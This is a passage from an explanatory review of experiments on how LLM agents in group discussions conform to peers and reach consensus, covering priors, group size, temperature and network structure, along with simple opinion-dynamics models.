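| Model | Early answer matched the final one, after reading peers | Early answer matched the final one, in reflection |
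|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In roughly half to two thirds of the answer changes that followed a discussion, the new answer was already the most likely one before the agent began to reason. The agent's written reasoning may have strengthened that choice, but it did not cause it. In the remaining cases, the answer still depended on what the agent wrote.

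In control runs on Qwen, replacing the agent's reasoning with a repeated neutral sentence left the gap between discussion and reflection intact. Replacing it with reasoning about a different question shrank the gap from 43 percentage points to 5, mainly because the reflection figure rose from 22 to 48 percent. It is not obvious why unrelated reasoning would make an agent more likely to choose the answer it later gives, so for now the exact percentages deserve some caution.

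Reasoning can still help an agent resist social pressure. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve models against a unanimous majority and found that asking them to reason before answering cut conformity from 13.3 to 6.7 percent. This is compatible with the result from Batra and colleagues, who examined only agents that changed their answers. Reasoning may stop some agents from following their peers and, in others, do little more than justify the decision to follow.

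### Who is said to have spoken

A message's effect can depend on its source. Batra and colleagues described a peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. In a separate test, they swapped the text labeled as the agent's own last response with the text of a peer that disagreed. The table converts their results into average changes in the odds of the answer the text supports.

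| Change in the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong record instead of poor | × 1.8 | × 2.4 | × 6.7 |
| Professor instead of member of the public | × 1.1 | × 1.0 | × 2.2 |
| Labeled as the agent's own instead of a peer's | × 2.1 | × 3.0 | × 3.7 |

In all three models, a peer's track record mattered more than its status. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Weighing sources this way is sensible if the descriptions are true, but the models could not check them. Anyone who can write a peer's description can therefore change that peer's influence.

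Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied the labels "self" and "peer" in a different way. They took cases in which an agent and its one peer disagreed, and measured how often the agent adopted the peer's answer (C) and how often it kept its own (O). They call C "conformity", but it includes changes that the agent would have made alone. In their model, an agent holds a belief weight α for each answer and adds a weight w that depends on whose answer it is:

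C − O = [(αₚ − αₛ) + (wₚ − wₛ)] / T

p stands for the peer's answer, s for the agent's own, and T for the total weight on all answers. *Identity bias* is the part that comes from wₚ − wₛ. To isolate it, Choi and colleagues removed the labels, so the agent saw two responses without knowing which was its own. The w terms should then cancel. If both agents are copies of one model, the α terms should also cancel on average, because each answer is equally likely to have come from either agent. In that case, C and O should be about equal.

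On medical questions with labels, agents running Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer 80.0 percent of the time and kept their own 19.2 percent of the time. Without labels, the rates were 51.2 and 48.8 percent, so the gap between them fell from 60.8 to 2.4 percentage points. Across five models and four sets of questions, labels shifted agents toward the peer in 18 of 20 cases. The gap without labels ranged from −15.7 to 11.1 points, so the model's assumptions hold only approximately.

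Most of the extra deference in the Qwen test was harmful. Removing the labels made the agent 64.3 percent less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one when the peer was wrong, but only 14.9 percent less likely to correct a wrong answer when the peer was right.

This result is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table above. Choi and colleagues found that labels usually make agents favor the peer's answer, while Batra and colleagues found that agents give a text more weight when it is labeled as their own. The choice of model cannot fully explain the difference, since both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B. But Choi and colleagues counted agents' final answers, whereas Batra and colleagues measured probabilities before the agents had reasoned. Using both measures on the same discussions would show whether the timing matters.

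When Ni and Zou replaced an agent's earlier answer with the words "answer submitted", the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in to three peers rose from 8 to 89 percent. Hiding the answer also made the larger Qwen model and Gemma give in more often, but it lowered the share for Llama from 90 to 71 percent. Whether an agent can see its own earlier answer may therefore matter more than anything its peers say, and hiding that answer can make the agent either more or less likely to give in.

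### A hidden belief that pulls agents back

Averaging models explain a change of opinion by the opinions that agents have stated. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* adds an unstated one. Each agent has a fixed internal belief, or *anchor*, which keeps pulling it whatever its peers say:

xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + α Σⱼ [xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)] + βᵢ [bᵢ − xᵢ(t)]

The sum runs over the peers that agent i reads, α is the strength of their pull, bᵢ is the anchor, and βᵢ is the strength of its pull. The formula reduces to DeGroot's averaging rule when βᵢ = 0, and becomes a form of the Friedkin–Johnsen model when the anchor equals the agent's first opinion.

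Suppose two agents start with credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a diagnosis, and both have an anchor of 0.9. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the first moves to 0.5 + 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.64 and the second to 0.6 − 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.67. Averaging their starting credences could not have moved either agent above 0.6.

When groups of three agents diagnosed diseases from symptoms, discussion sometimes raised credence in a diagnosis above every agent's starting value. In one discussion among Llama-3.1-70B agents, credence in COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93. Credence in the correct diagnosis exceeded the highest starting value by more than 0.10 in 77 percent of Llama discussions, compared with 23 percent for Qwen3-32B and 27 percent for gpt-oss-20b.

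A model with more parameters will nearly always fit past data better, so the researchers estimated the anchors from two discussions of a case and used them to predict a third. For Llama, the anchor model explained 44 percent of the variation in how opinions moved, and the averaging models explained about 5 percent. For Qwen, it explained 8 percent, slightly less than the averaging models did. For gpt-oss, its predictions were worse than assuming the average movement every time. The evidence for hidden anchors therefore comes almost entirely from Llama on ten medical cases.

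The anchor is also inferred from the agents' stated probabilities, and another steady influence could produce the same pattern. For example, an agent might state higher probabilities each time it repeats a diagnosis. A reflection control would show how each agent's credences change without any messages. An anchor need not be near the truth either, since the Llama groups were right in only 43 percent of discussions, compared with 57 percent for each of the other two models.

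*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) takes the simpler view that agents are pulled toward their first opinions, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. This view may suit some language models, but it fits poorly with the Llama discussions in which opinions moved outside their starting range.

Ni and Zou asked agents questions that required an intermediate fact nobody stated. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, for instance, an agent has to work out that the country is Spain. When an agent gave its peers' wrong answer, Ni and Zou looked for the intermediate fact inside the model. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is disposed to produce, and checked whether the fact ranked among the top 100 words.

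Among agents that gave in to the majority, the fact behind their original answer ranked in the top 100 more often than an unrelated fact of the same kind. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 24 for Gemma and 3 for Llama. Llama's difference rose to 25 points when the agents could not see their earlier answer. So agents can state the majority's answer while still computing a step toward their own.

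Ni and Zou do not call this a belief, because the model may work out the fact again each time it reads the question, without using it to answer. To test whether the fact could affect the answer, they strengthened the model's internal signal for it. In the Qwen models, it could. At the most effective setting, the original answer returned in 41 percent of tests on Qwen3.5-4B and 19 percent on Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 percent when they strengthened the signal for an unrelated fact. Gemma and Llama showed no such effect.

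### When is it reasonable to follow the majority?

An agent can have good reason to abandon its answer when three others disagree. Suppose each agent is right 70 percent of the time on true-or-false questions, and their errors are independent. One agent says "true" and three peers say "false". Each answer favors its side by odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 7/3. The agent's own answer cancels one of its peers', which leaves odds of (7/3)² ≈ 5.4 in favor of "false", a probability of about 84 percent, so the agent should switch.

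If the three peers instead always make the same mistakes, they provide only as much evidence as one agent, and the probability of "false" is 50 percent. Copies of one model probably fall between these cases because they share their training. After the first round they have also read one another's answers, so their later agreement is weaker evidence.

In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, conformity helped slightly more often than it hurt. Of the 960 changes they classified as strict conformity, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Of the agents that kept a wrong answer, 49 percent had no peer with the right one, so they could not have improved by conforming. When the researchers compared agents whose original answers had equal support, those that were wrong and had a correct peer adopted the right answer 33.1 percent of the time,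 while those that were right adopted a wrong answer 24.4 percent of the time. The agents were therefore responding to more than the number of peers behind each answer, although in the other models the difference between helpful and harmful changes was too small to tell which was more common.

It can also make sense to rely on peers more when a question is hard. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. The agents that followed Shu's fabricated verdicts may also have been reasonable, since they were not told that the verdicts were random.

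Psychologists distinguish *informational* influence, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, from *normative* influence, in which they go along to fit in. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate the two. A model first fills in the same blank many times alone, and then peers suggest either a word it often chose or one it never chose. Adopting a word it never chose is closer to normative influence, though a model that trusted its peers' knowledge might do the same. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that agents followed a speaker more when the prompt gave it attributes of an influential speaker, and warns that even a shirt color could come to signal influence. Following a speaker because of such attributes is harder to explain as a response to evidence.

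An agent may repeat an answer because it has just read it, rather than because it is weighing evidence or conforming to the group. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) keeps the suggested answer in the prompt but removes any mention of who gave it, and attributes most apparent conformity to the presence of the answer itself.

Existing data cannot show how much each of these contributes, because they all predict that agents will move toward an answer that appears often in the prompt. A better experiment would keep the answers the same and change only what agents are told about where they came from. One group would learn that three peers had worked separately, and another that two of the three had copied the third. An agent that treats answers as evidence should follow the majority less often when it results from copying, while an agent that merely repeats or fits in should follow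 it equally often in both cases.

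## What decides which answer the group settles on?

In the Bitcoin discussions of Yazici and colleagues, groups that began mostly in favor could end up against. Something other than simple averaging must have changed their opinions, because averaging would make the final answer depend only on the agents' starting opinions and on the network, meaning which agents read which. The model's prior is the most likely influence, and the number of agents may matter too.

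### Starting opinions or the prior?

Dongxu Yang's *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* separates starting opinions from the prior by setting them against each other. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a claim and assign each agent an opinion on it from 0 to 100. Vary the starting mean from group to group.
2. Let each group discuss the claim, and record its mean opinion at the end.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the final mean from the starting mean.
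4. Read the slope of the line. A slope near 1 means that a group starting 10 points higher also ends about 10 points higher, as it would if the agents averaged. A slope near 0 means that groups end in the same place wherever they start, so the prior has decided.

To see where slopes in between come from, suppose that in each round an agent gives weight γ to the average opinion of the agents it reads, weight η to the model's prior p, and the remaining weight to its own first opinion:

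xᵢ(t + 1) = γ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − γ − η) xᵢ(0) + η p

If all agents have equal influence, averaging leaves the group's mean unchanged. Once opinions stop moving, the final mean m* must therefore satisfy m* = γ m* + (1 − γ − η) m₀ + η p, where m₀ is the starting mean. Solving for m* gives

m* = (1 − κ) m₀ + κ p, where κ = η / (1 − γ)

and the slope is 1 − κ. With γ = 0.5, η = 0.2 and a prior of 20, κ is 0.4. A group that starts at 80 ends at 56, and one that starts at 30 ends at 26. The starting means differ by 50 points and the final means by 30, so the slope is 0.6.

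If no agent ever changed its opinion, every final mean would equal the starting mean and the slope would be exactly 1, so an experimenter who finds a slope near 1 must also check that the agents moved closer together. The slope can also depend on the length of the discussion. Yang found that agents that moved gave almost no weight to their first opinion, contrary to the formula above. If they start each round from their latest opinion, the prior pulls them a little further every time, and the slope after t rounds is (1 − η)ᵗ. A pull of 5 percent per round (η = 0.05) would give a slope of 0.81 after four rounds but 0.08 after 50. Yang's discussions lasted only a few rounds, so the prior might still decide the answer in a longer one.

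Yang tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on six claims, with five runs for each pairing of model and claim. The table shows how many points the mean opinion moved from start to end.

| Claim | DeepSeek | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three debatable claims (remote work, social media, nuclear power) | −0.2 to +0.8 | −1.0 to −0.7 | +0.3 to +0.6 | −0.3 to 0.0 |
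| Genetically modified food is safe | +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On the first four claims, groups of every model ended about where they started, and the slopes were close to 1. Together, these results suggest that the starting opinions decided the outcome. A strong prior near the middle of the scale would also leave the average almost unchanged, but it would not produce slopes close to 1.

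The models behaved differently on the two settled facts. Claude's slope for the flat Earth was −0.07, so its groups ended up near the rating of 2 that Claude gives alone, wherever they had started. GPT-5.5 groups moved just as far, while Gemini groups kept the average Yang had assigned them. DeepSeek's shift on vaccines was −6.5 points with a margin of error of only 1.8, so a weak pull from the prior describes it better than averaging, which is how Yang classifies it. If DeepSeek's prior is near 0 and its groups started at an average of 48, the formula gives the prior a weight of about 14 percent for vaccines and 38 percent for the flat Earth.

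These two priors lie at the very bottom of the scale, where a group that drifted downward for some other reason would also end up. Yang therefore repeated the test with three percentages that lie further inside the scale: how much of the Earth's surface is water (71%), how much of the human body is water (60%) and how much of the air is oxygen (21%). The table gives the slopes, each from three runs.

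| Model | Water on Earth | Water in the body | Oxygen in air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

On the first question, Qwen groups that started at 15 rose to 71 and groups that started at 90 fell to 71, a pattern that the ends of the scale cannot explain. GPT-5.5 and Claude groups behaved the same way on two of the facts. They moved less strongly toward the answer on body water, possibly because the percentage varies from person to person, which makes the answer less definite.

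DeepSeek and Gemini groups mostly settled near their starting mean, even on facts that these models surely know. Perhaps their agents treated the assigned opinion as a role to play. If so, the models' prior might have more influence in groups whose agents start with their own answers.

Yang used these results to reconsider a well-known early experiment. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023), Chuang and colleagues reported that agents tended to converge on accurate beliefs, and attributed this to a built-in bias toward accuracy. Yang argues that this explanation combines two separate processes. On debatable claims, groups average their members' opinions, regardless of accuracy. On settled facts, some models return to the answers they would have given alone, and others do not. Yang ran new discussions with newer models, so the results show that the bias is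 not universal but cannot establish what happened in the 2023 discussions.

Yang calls a consensus an "artifact" when the prior determines it. The label makes sense for researchers who use agents as stand-ins for people, because the agents would have reached the same answer without any discussion. An engineer who wants correct answers may welcome this kind of consensus, as long as the prior is right.

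### The pull of one neighbor and of several

Yang also measured how strongly agents influence one another. An agent with a given opinion reads one neighbor's opinion, which the experimenter varies across the scale, and then states a new opinion. The *coupling gain* is the number of points the agent's new opinion rises for each point added to the neighbor's. It is 0 for an agent that ignores its neighbor and 1 for an agent that copies it.

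In this test, DeepSeek was the easiest model to influence and Claude the hardest. A number with no speaker attached moved the agents about as much as one with a speaker (0.50 against 0.47 for DeepSeek, and 0.09 against 0.11 for Claude, in a separate control), so the influence was not especially social. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* also finds that most apparent conformity persists when the prompt names no source.

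To test whether DeepSeek groups reach agreement most easily, Yang had groups of six agents argue in ordinary prose for four rounds. Yang also measured, separately, how far an agent shifted toward several neighbors who argued for a different position.

| Model | Pull of one neighbor giving a number | Pull of a group arguing in prose | Final spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
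| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The influence of a single neighbor, measured by coupling gain, predicted the opposite of what happened. The two models with the lowest gains converged, and the other three stayed divided. The influence of a group correctly predicted which of the five models would converge.

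The change from numbers to prose is part of the explanation. When the single neighbor wrote an argument instead of a number, GPT-5.5's coupling gain rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27. But this doesn't explain DeepSeek's result, because one neighbor's prose still moved it and a group's prose did not. In any model that adds or averages the influence of neighbors, several neighbors who agree must have at least as much influence as one of them. This held for groups that exchanged numbers, where going from one neighbor to five raised the coupling gain from 0.15 to 0.42 for Claude and from 0.18 to 0.67 for GPT-5.5. Yang suggests that agents in a prose discussion respond to whether their neighbors agree with one another, which averaging ignores, but did not test this.

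Adding eleven models with public weights brought the sample to sixteen. Models with a stronger group pull tended to end with a smaller spread (a correlation of −0.70), so group pull accounts for about half the variation in final spread. Mixtral-8x22B was the clearest exception, with a strong group pull but little convergence. There is weaker evidence that models with a stronger group pull have a weaker one-neighbor pull. Across 15 models the rank correlation was −0.48, and a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

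DeepSeek agents therefore averaged their opinions when they exchanged numbers but kept their own opinions when they exchanged arguments. Even for a single model, whether starting opinions or the prior decides the outcome can depend on the format of the exchange, so experimenters have to measure influence in the format the agents will use.

### How group size changes the outcome

When agents choose between two meaningless labels, they have almost no prior preference, which leaves only their tendency to follow others. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave half the agents in a group one letter and the other half another. At each step, a randomly chosen agent read a list of all the other agents with their current letters and picked a letter. The researchers swapped the two letters at random between steps to cancel any preference for either.

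If N₊ of the N agents hold the first option and N₋ hold the second, the group's mean opinion is m = (N₊ − N₋) / N. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 or −1 when it is unanimous. In nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first option closely followed the rule

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β is the *majority force*. At β = 0 an agent chooses at random, and at a very high β it nearly always joins the majority.

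Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first option, so m is 0.2. With β = 0.9, an agent chooses that option 59 percent of the time, slightly less than the option's current share of 60 percent, so the majority tends to shrink. With β = 1.5, an agent chooses it 65 percent of the time, and the majority tends to grow.

If every agent chose again according to this rule, the new mean opinion would on average be 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm). The group therefore comes to rest where

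m = tanh(βm)

For β = 0.9, the only solution is m = 0. The tanh of a positive number is smaller than the number, so tanh(0.9m) is less than 0.9m and any majority shrinks. A mean opinion of 0.50 falls to 0.42, then 0.36, then 0.32, and continues toward 0.

For β = 1.5, m = 0 is still a solution but an unstable one, because tanh(1.5m) is greater than m when m is small and positive. A mean opinion of 0.50 now rises to 0.64, 0.74 and 0.80, and levels off at about 0.86, where 93 percent of the agents hold the same option. By symmetry, m ≈ −0.86 is also a solution, with the same majority for the other option. An evenly split group moves toward one of the two by chance.

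Unanimity requires a stronger majority force β. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the other option with probability roughly e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, and this number falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same rule by calculating the random fluctuations more carefully. Below the threshold, the time to unanimity grows exponentially with group size, so a large group will in practice never become unanimous.

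For most of the models, β also fell as the list of peers grew longer, so above a critical group size the agents could no longer reach unanimity. The estimated critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The journal version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, came out in 2026, but the models date from 2023 and 2024, so these sizes are now of historical interest.

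It is less obvious why a longer list should weaken the majority force, since the models could count. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly identified the more frequent letter 80 percent of the time in a sequence of 501 letters where neither letter made up more than about 60 percent, but its agents could not follow a majority even in groups of 20. De Marzo and colleagues concluded that the limit comes from the social framing of the prompt.

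Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with the same prompt and six models but reached a different conclusion. Agents followed a large majority (75 percent of the list) at every group size, and only small majorities had less effect in longer lists. When Itkin added the exact tally to the prompt, GPT-4o's majority force stopped falling and its size limit disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even small majorities without the tally and showed no size limit.

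The limit therefore seems to depend on how an agent counts the opinions in a long list while choosing its own. GPT-4o could count them, since it stayed accurate on long lists when Itkin asked only which opinion was more common. The tally also added a sentence to the prompt, and Itkin did not test whether a different added sentence would have the same effect.

Itkin's own size limits, such as about 900 agents for GPT-4o, mark the group size at which β falls to 1 and a lasting majority becomes impossible. Unanimity fails in much smaller groups, so these limits are not comparable with the earlier ones. Itkin reports no limit for DeepSeek, whose β stayed at about 1.9, but by the rule β = ½ ln N, a DeepSeek group would stop reaching unanimity at about 45 agents. A larger group would keep a stable majority of 97 percent.

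Agreement does not always get harder as groups grow. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), larger groups nearly always agreed, and size affected which answer won. The agents played a naming game in random pairs, choosing between two words and gaining 100 points for a match or losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings and was not told to bring the whole population into agreement.

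An agent with so short a memory and only two words to choose from can be in just 1,365 states. The researchers recorded the model's probability of choosing each word in every state, then simulated populations from these records without calling the model again. They checked that the simulations closely matched games between actual agents.

GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no preference before their first meeting. Yet populations settled on "African" more often than not, and larger populations did so more reliably.

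| Agents | Share of agreeing populations that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Population size affects the outcome much as it does in a majority vote. If each voter has a 55 percent chance of choosing A, then A wins a majority 57 percent of the time with three voters, 84 percent with 101 and 99.9 percent with 1,001. A few chance meetings can decide the outcome in a small population, but in a large one chance averages out and even a slight advantage is enough to win.

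The advantage may not show in an agent's first choice, because an agent that starts out neutral may still give up one word more readily than the other after a failed meeting. Interaction could even reverse a preference. Llama 3.1 agents without memories favored "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Agents running the four models had almost the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his". Testing a single agent before any discussion therefore doesn't reliably predict what a population will choose.

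The distribution of times to consensus also changed with population size. Very small populations settled on one word or the other within a few rounds. In medium-sized populations, the typical time grew with the logarithm of the population size, and most runs took a similar time, but some took far longer. As populations grew further, runs that ended on the less favored word took longer than the others and then stopped occurring, and the remaining times clustered more tightly around a single value.

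A few populations never agreed. Large Llama populations choosing between "less" and "more" stayed mixed because agents moved away from whichever word became dominant. For some other pairs, Flint and colleagues calculated that a large population would stay with either word once nearly everyone used it. Their agents always began without memories, but a population that started with a large majority for the less favored word might well have kept it. For these pairs, starting opinions could still decide the outcome, whatever the population's size.

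The results of the two kinds of experiment are compatible because group size affected the agents differently. In the letter experiment, each agent had to read a list as long as the group, so its task got harder as the group grew. In the naming game, each agent met one partner at a time and remembered five meetings, regardless of group size.

### When a small bias becomes a consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, combines majority-following and the prior in one equation. Suppose that agents choose between two options, each agent reads z others, and c measures how strongly one peer's choice influences it. Let b be the model's own bias toward one option and T the noise in its choices, which Okawa equates with the sampling temperature. In simplified notation, the mean opinion then follows

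m(t + 1) = tanh [(c z m(t) + b) / T]

Without bias, this is the rule from the letter experiment with β = cz/T. A lasting majority becomes possible when

cz / T ≳ 1

and near this threshold a small bias can grow into a near-unanimous opinion. Take 11 agents that each read the other 10, with c = 0.1 and a slight bias of b = 0.05. At T = 1.5 the ratio is 0.67, and the group settles at m ≈ 0.10, with 55 percent of agents on the favored side. At T = 0.5 the ratio is 2, and the same bias takes the group to m ≈ 0.97, or 98 percent. In an infinitely large group the change at the threshold would be abrupt, but in groups of 3 to 10 agents random variation smooths it into a gradual rise.

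Okawa tested the equation on questions with no right answer. Agents chose between the symbols O and I, or decided whether Jane or John should get a set of tasks. Okawa could bias the agents toward one option by directly raising its probability by an adjustable amount. As the equation predicts, groups at low temperatures reached near-unanimity within a few rounds even when the bias was weak, while groups at high temperatures often stayed mixed. Letting each agent read fewer peers also weakened the consensus.

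The pattern carried over to more practical tasks. At low temperatures, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents building stock portfolios quickly concentrated on American companies, and six GPT-3.5 agents judging pairs of responses came to favor those GPT-3.5 had written. The GPT-3.5 agents' judgments also matched human ratings less well than at higher temperatures.

Low temperature makes separate copies of a model answer more alike even if they never communicate, so some of this agreement may not come from discussion. In the practical tasks, the bias increased after round 0, which suggests that discussion contributed. But Okawa's estimates of conformity on the Jane and John task were negative for the GPT models. Agents with negative conformity could not cross the threshold at any temperature, so a consensus among them would have to come from their individual biases.

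The equation also should not be applied to large groups. It multiplies conformity by the number of peers, which implies that each additional peer strengthens the majority's influence, but De Marzo and colleagues found that the majority force usually weakened as groups grew. They also found that raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made little difference to how their agents followed majorities, which is hard to reconcile with a noise level that rises with temperature.

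Mixing models weakened the biased consensus. Okawa varied the added bias in groups of three identical agents (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3) and in groups with one agent of each kind. On the scale from −1 to 1, the final mean opinion ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the single-model groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones. Each model has its own bias and responds to its peers with a different strength, so the models reach their tipping points under different conditions and a mixed group responds more gradually. Okawa estimated each model's parameters from the single-model groups alone and used them to closely predict the behavior of the mixed groups.

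Groups of agents set to different temperatures were also less biased than groups set to a single temperature, and performed better on both practical tasks. But mixing helps only if the members have different biases. If all the models lean the same way, a mixed group will too.

### What the network changes

Yazici and colleagues found that the connections between agents determine how fast they agree, while Dhayalkar found that connections explain almost none of the variation in the agents' final position. Both findings can be true because the differences between agents change according to different rules than the position of the whole group.

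Suppose that six agents with a mean opinion of 60 repeatedly average their opinions, and that the prior, at 20, gets 10 percent of the weight in every round. In one version, every agent reads all the others and weighs all six opinions equally. In the other, the agents form a ring, and each weighs its own opinion and those of its two neighbors equally. The fully connected agents agree after one round, while up to 8 percent of the original disagreement can remain on the ring after five. The network affects how quickly the agents agree but not their mean opinion, which in both versions is 43.6 after five rounds and 24.9 after 20, and eventually settles at the prior of 20.

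In Yang's prose discussions, Claude and GPT-5.5 agents converged faster when each read more of the others. After four rounds, the spread of their opinions was about 35 points when each agent read two neighbors, about 8 when it read four, and less than 5 when it read all the others. Opinions within the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed far apart in all three networks, so more connections brought agents closer together only where they changed their opinions readily.

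Agents in a divided network can still move toward each other's answers. Yang started two loosely connected communities at opposite ends of the opinion scale and let them exchange numbers. With no special instructions, the gap between them shrank to between 38 and 55 percent of its original size, depending on the model. When the instructions gave the agents a confirmation bias, the gap did not shrink.

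The network should matter more to the final answer when the prior is weak and some agents have more influence than others. On a debatable claim, where groups average their opinions, an agent that everyone reads can pull the result toward its own starting opinion, as stubborn agent A did in the DeGroot example. This can't happen in the six-agent calculation, which gives every agent equal influence. Experiments that assign starting opinions at random also tend to hide the effect, because the most influential agents then start with the same opinions as everyone else on average.

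A sparse network can also keep a group from settling on a single answer. Hirota and colleagues connected agents in a ring and had them average times of day. In the groups that stayed spread around the clock, each agent already held the average of the opinions it could see, so further rounds would have changed nothing.

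## Does discussion move groups toward the right answer?

A group can settle on an answer because most agents began with it, because the underlying model is biased toward it, or because an agent whose messages many others read happened to hold it. None of these is a reason to expect the answer to be right. Discussion moves a group toward the truth only if agents give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. To be worth doing, it must also produce better answers than a vote on the agents' initial answers, and better answers than having the agents try again without discussion.

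### Measuring a gain

*Accuracy by round* is the share of individual agents' answers, or of majority answers, that are right after each round. The two measures can differ. If two of three agents are right and the third joins them, individual accuracy rises from 67 to 100 percent, but the majority answer doesn't change. In the GPT-4o experiment by Hao and colleagues, a round of discussion raised individual accuracy on contested questions from 36.9 to 45.9 percent, but majority accuracy over all 4,900 questions rose only from 76.22 to 77.35 percent. Agents that saw only their own earlier answers improved less individually, to 42.2 percent on contested questions, but their majority also reached 77.35 percent overall, and they used far fewer tokens.

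Behind any change in accuracy are four *transitions*: an agent can stay right, stay wrong, go from right to wrong or go from wrong to right. Let a be the share of agents that are right, v the share of right agents that become wrong, and r the share of wrong agents that become right. The change in accuracy over a round is then

(1 − a) r − a v

When 60 percent of agents are right, r must be more than one and a half times v for accuracy to rise, because more agents can switch from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On difficult exam questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna measured r = 18.9 percent and v = 12.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. They described this exchange as constructive for individual agents and blamed the vote for the group's poor result. But at those rates, gains and losses cancel once 59.4 percent of agents are right. An agent working alone scored 57.3 percent, and the agents ended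 the discussion at 59.9 percent, so there was little individual improvement for the vote to undo.

The *gain over a round-0 vote* is the accuracy of the final majority answer minus that of the initial majority answer. It excludes what voting alone achieves but includes any benefit of answering again, which only a reflection control removes. Wrong unanimity needs to be reported separately, because a group can become unanimous on a wrong answer without its majority answer changing.

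### Discussion as a fair game

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) argues that discussion does not change an agent's expected belief in the right answer. Such a quantity is called a *martingale*. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, because each bet can raise or lower it, but the expected amount after the bet equals the current amount.

In their model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. If the tallies add up to A and the right answer's tally is pA, the agent's belief in the right answer is p, and it gives that answer with probability p. (Formally, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a *Dirichlet distribution* with these tallies and then draws an answer from that set, which comes to the same thing on average.) In the next round, the agent reads n answers, including its own, and adds one to the matching tally for each. If c of the n answers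 are right, its new belief is

p′ = (pA + c) / (A + n)

If n agents answer and c of them are right, the expected value of c is the sum of the agents' beliefs in the right answer. If those beliefs average p, the sum is np, and the expected new belief is (pA + np) / (A + n) = p.

Suppose an agent's tallies are 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is p = 0.6, and it reads three answers from agents with the same belief. If all three are right, its belief rises to 6/8 = 0.75, and if all three are wrong, it falls to 3/8 = 0.375. On average it reads 1.8 right answers, so its expected belief is (3 + 1.8)/8 = 0.6, the same as before.

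The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another, because they start with the same tallies and add the same answers. On a ring, agents read different neighbors, so their beliefs diverge and the condition fails for individual agents. The group's average belief still stays the same in expectation if all agents have tallies of the same size and the same number of neighbors.

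The more important assumption is that the update rule adds one to an answer's tally whether the answer is right or wrong, so a sound argument has no more effect than a bad one. Agents also never check their work or return to their model's prior. Under these assumptions, discussion unsurprisingly fails to help. The theorem is best read as a baseline. If real groups do improve, their agents must be doing something other than counting answers.

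### Why voting can beat talking

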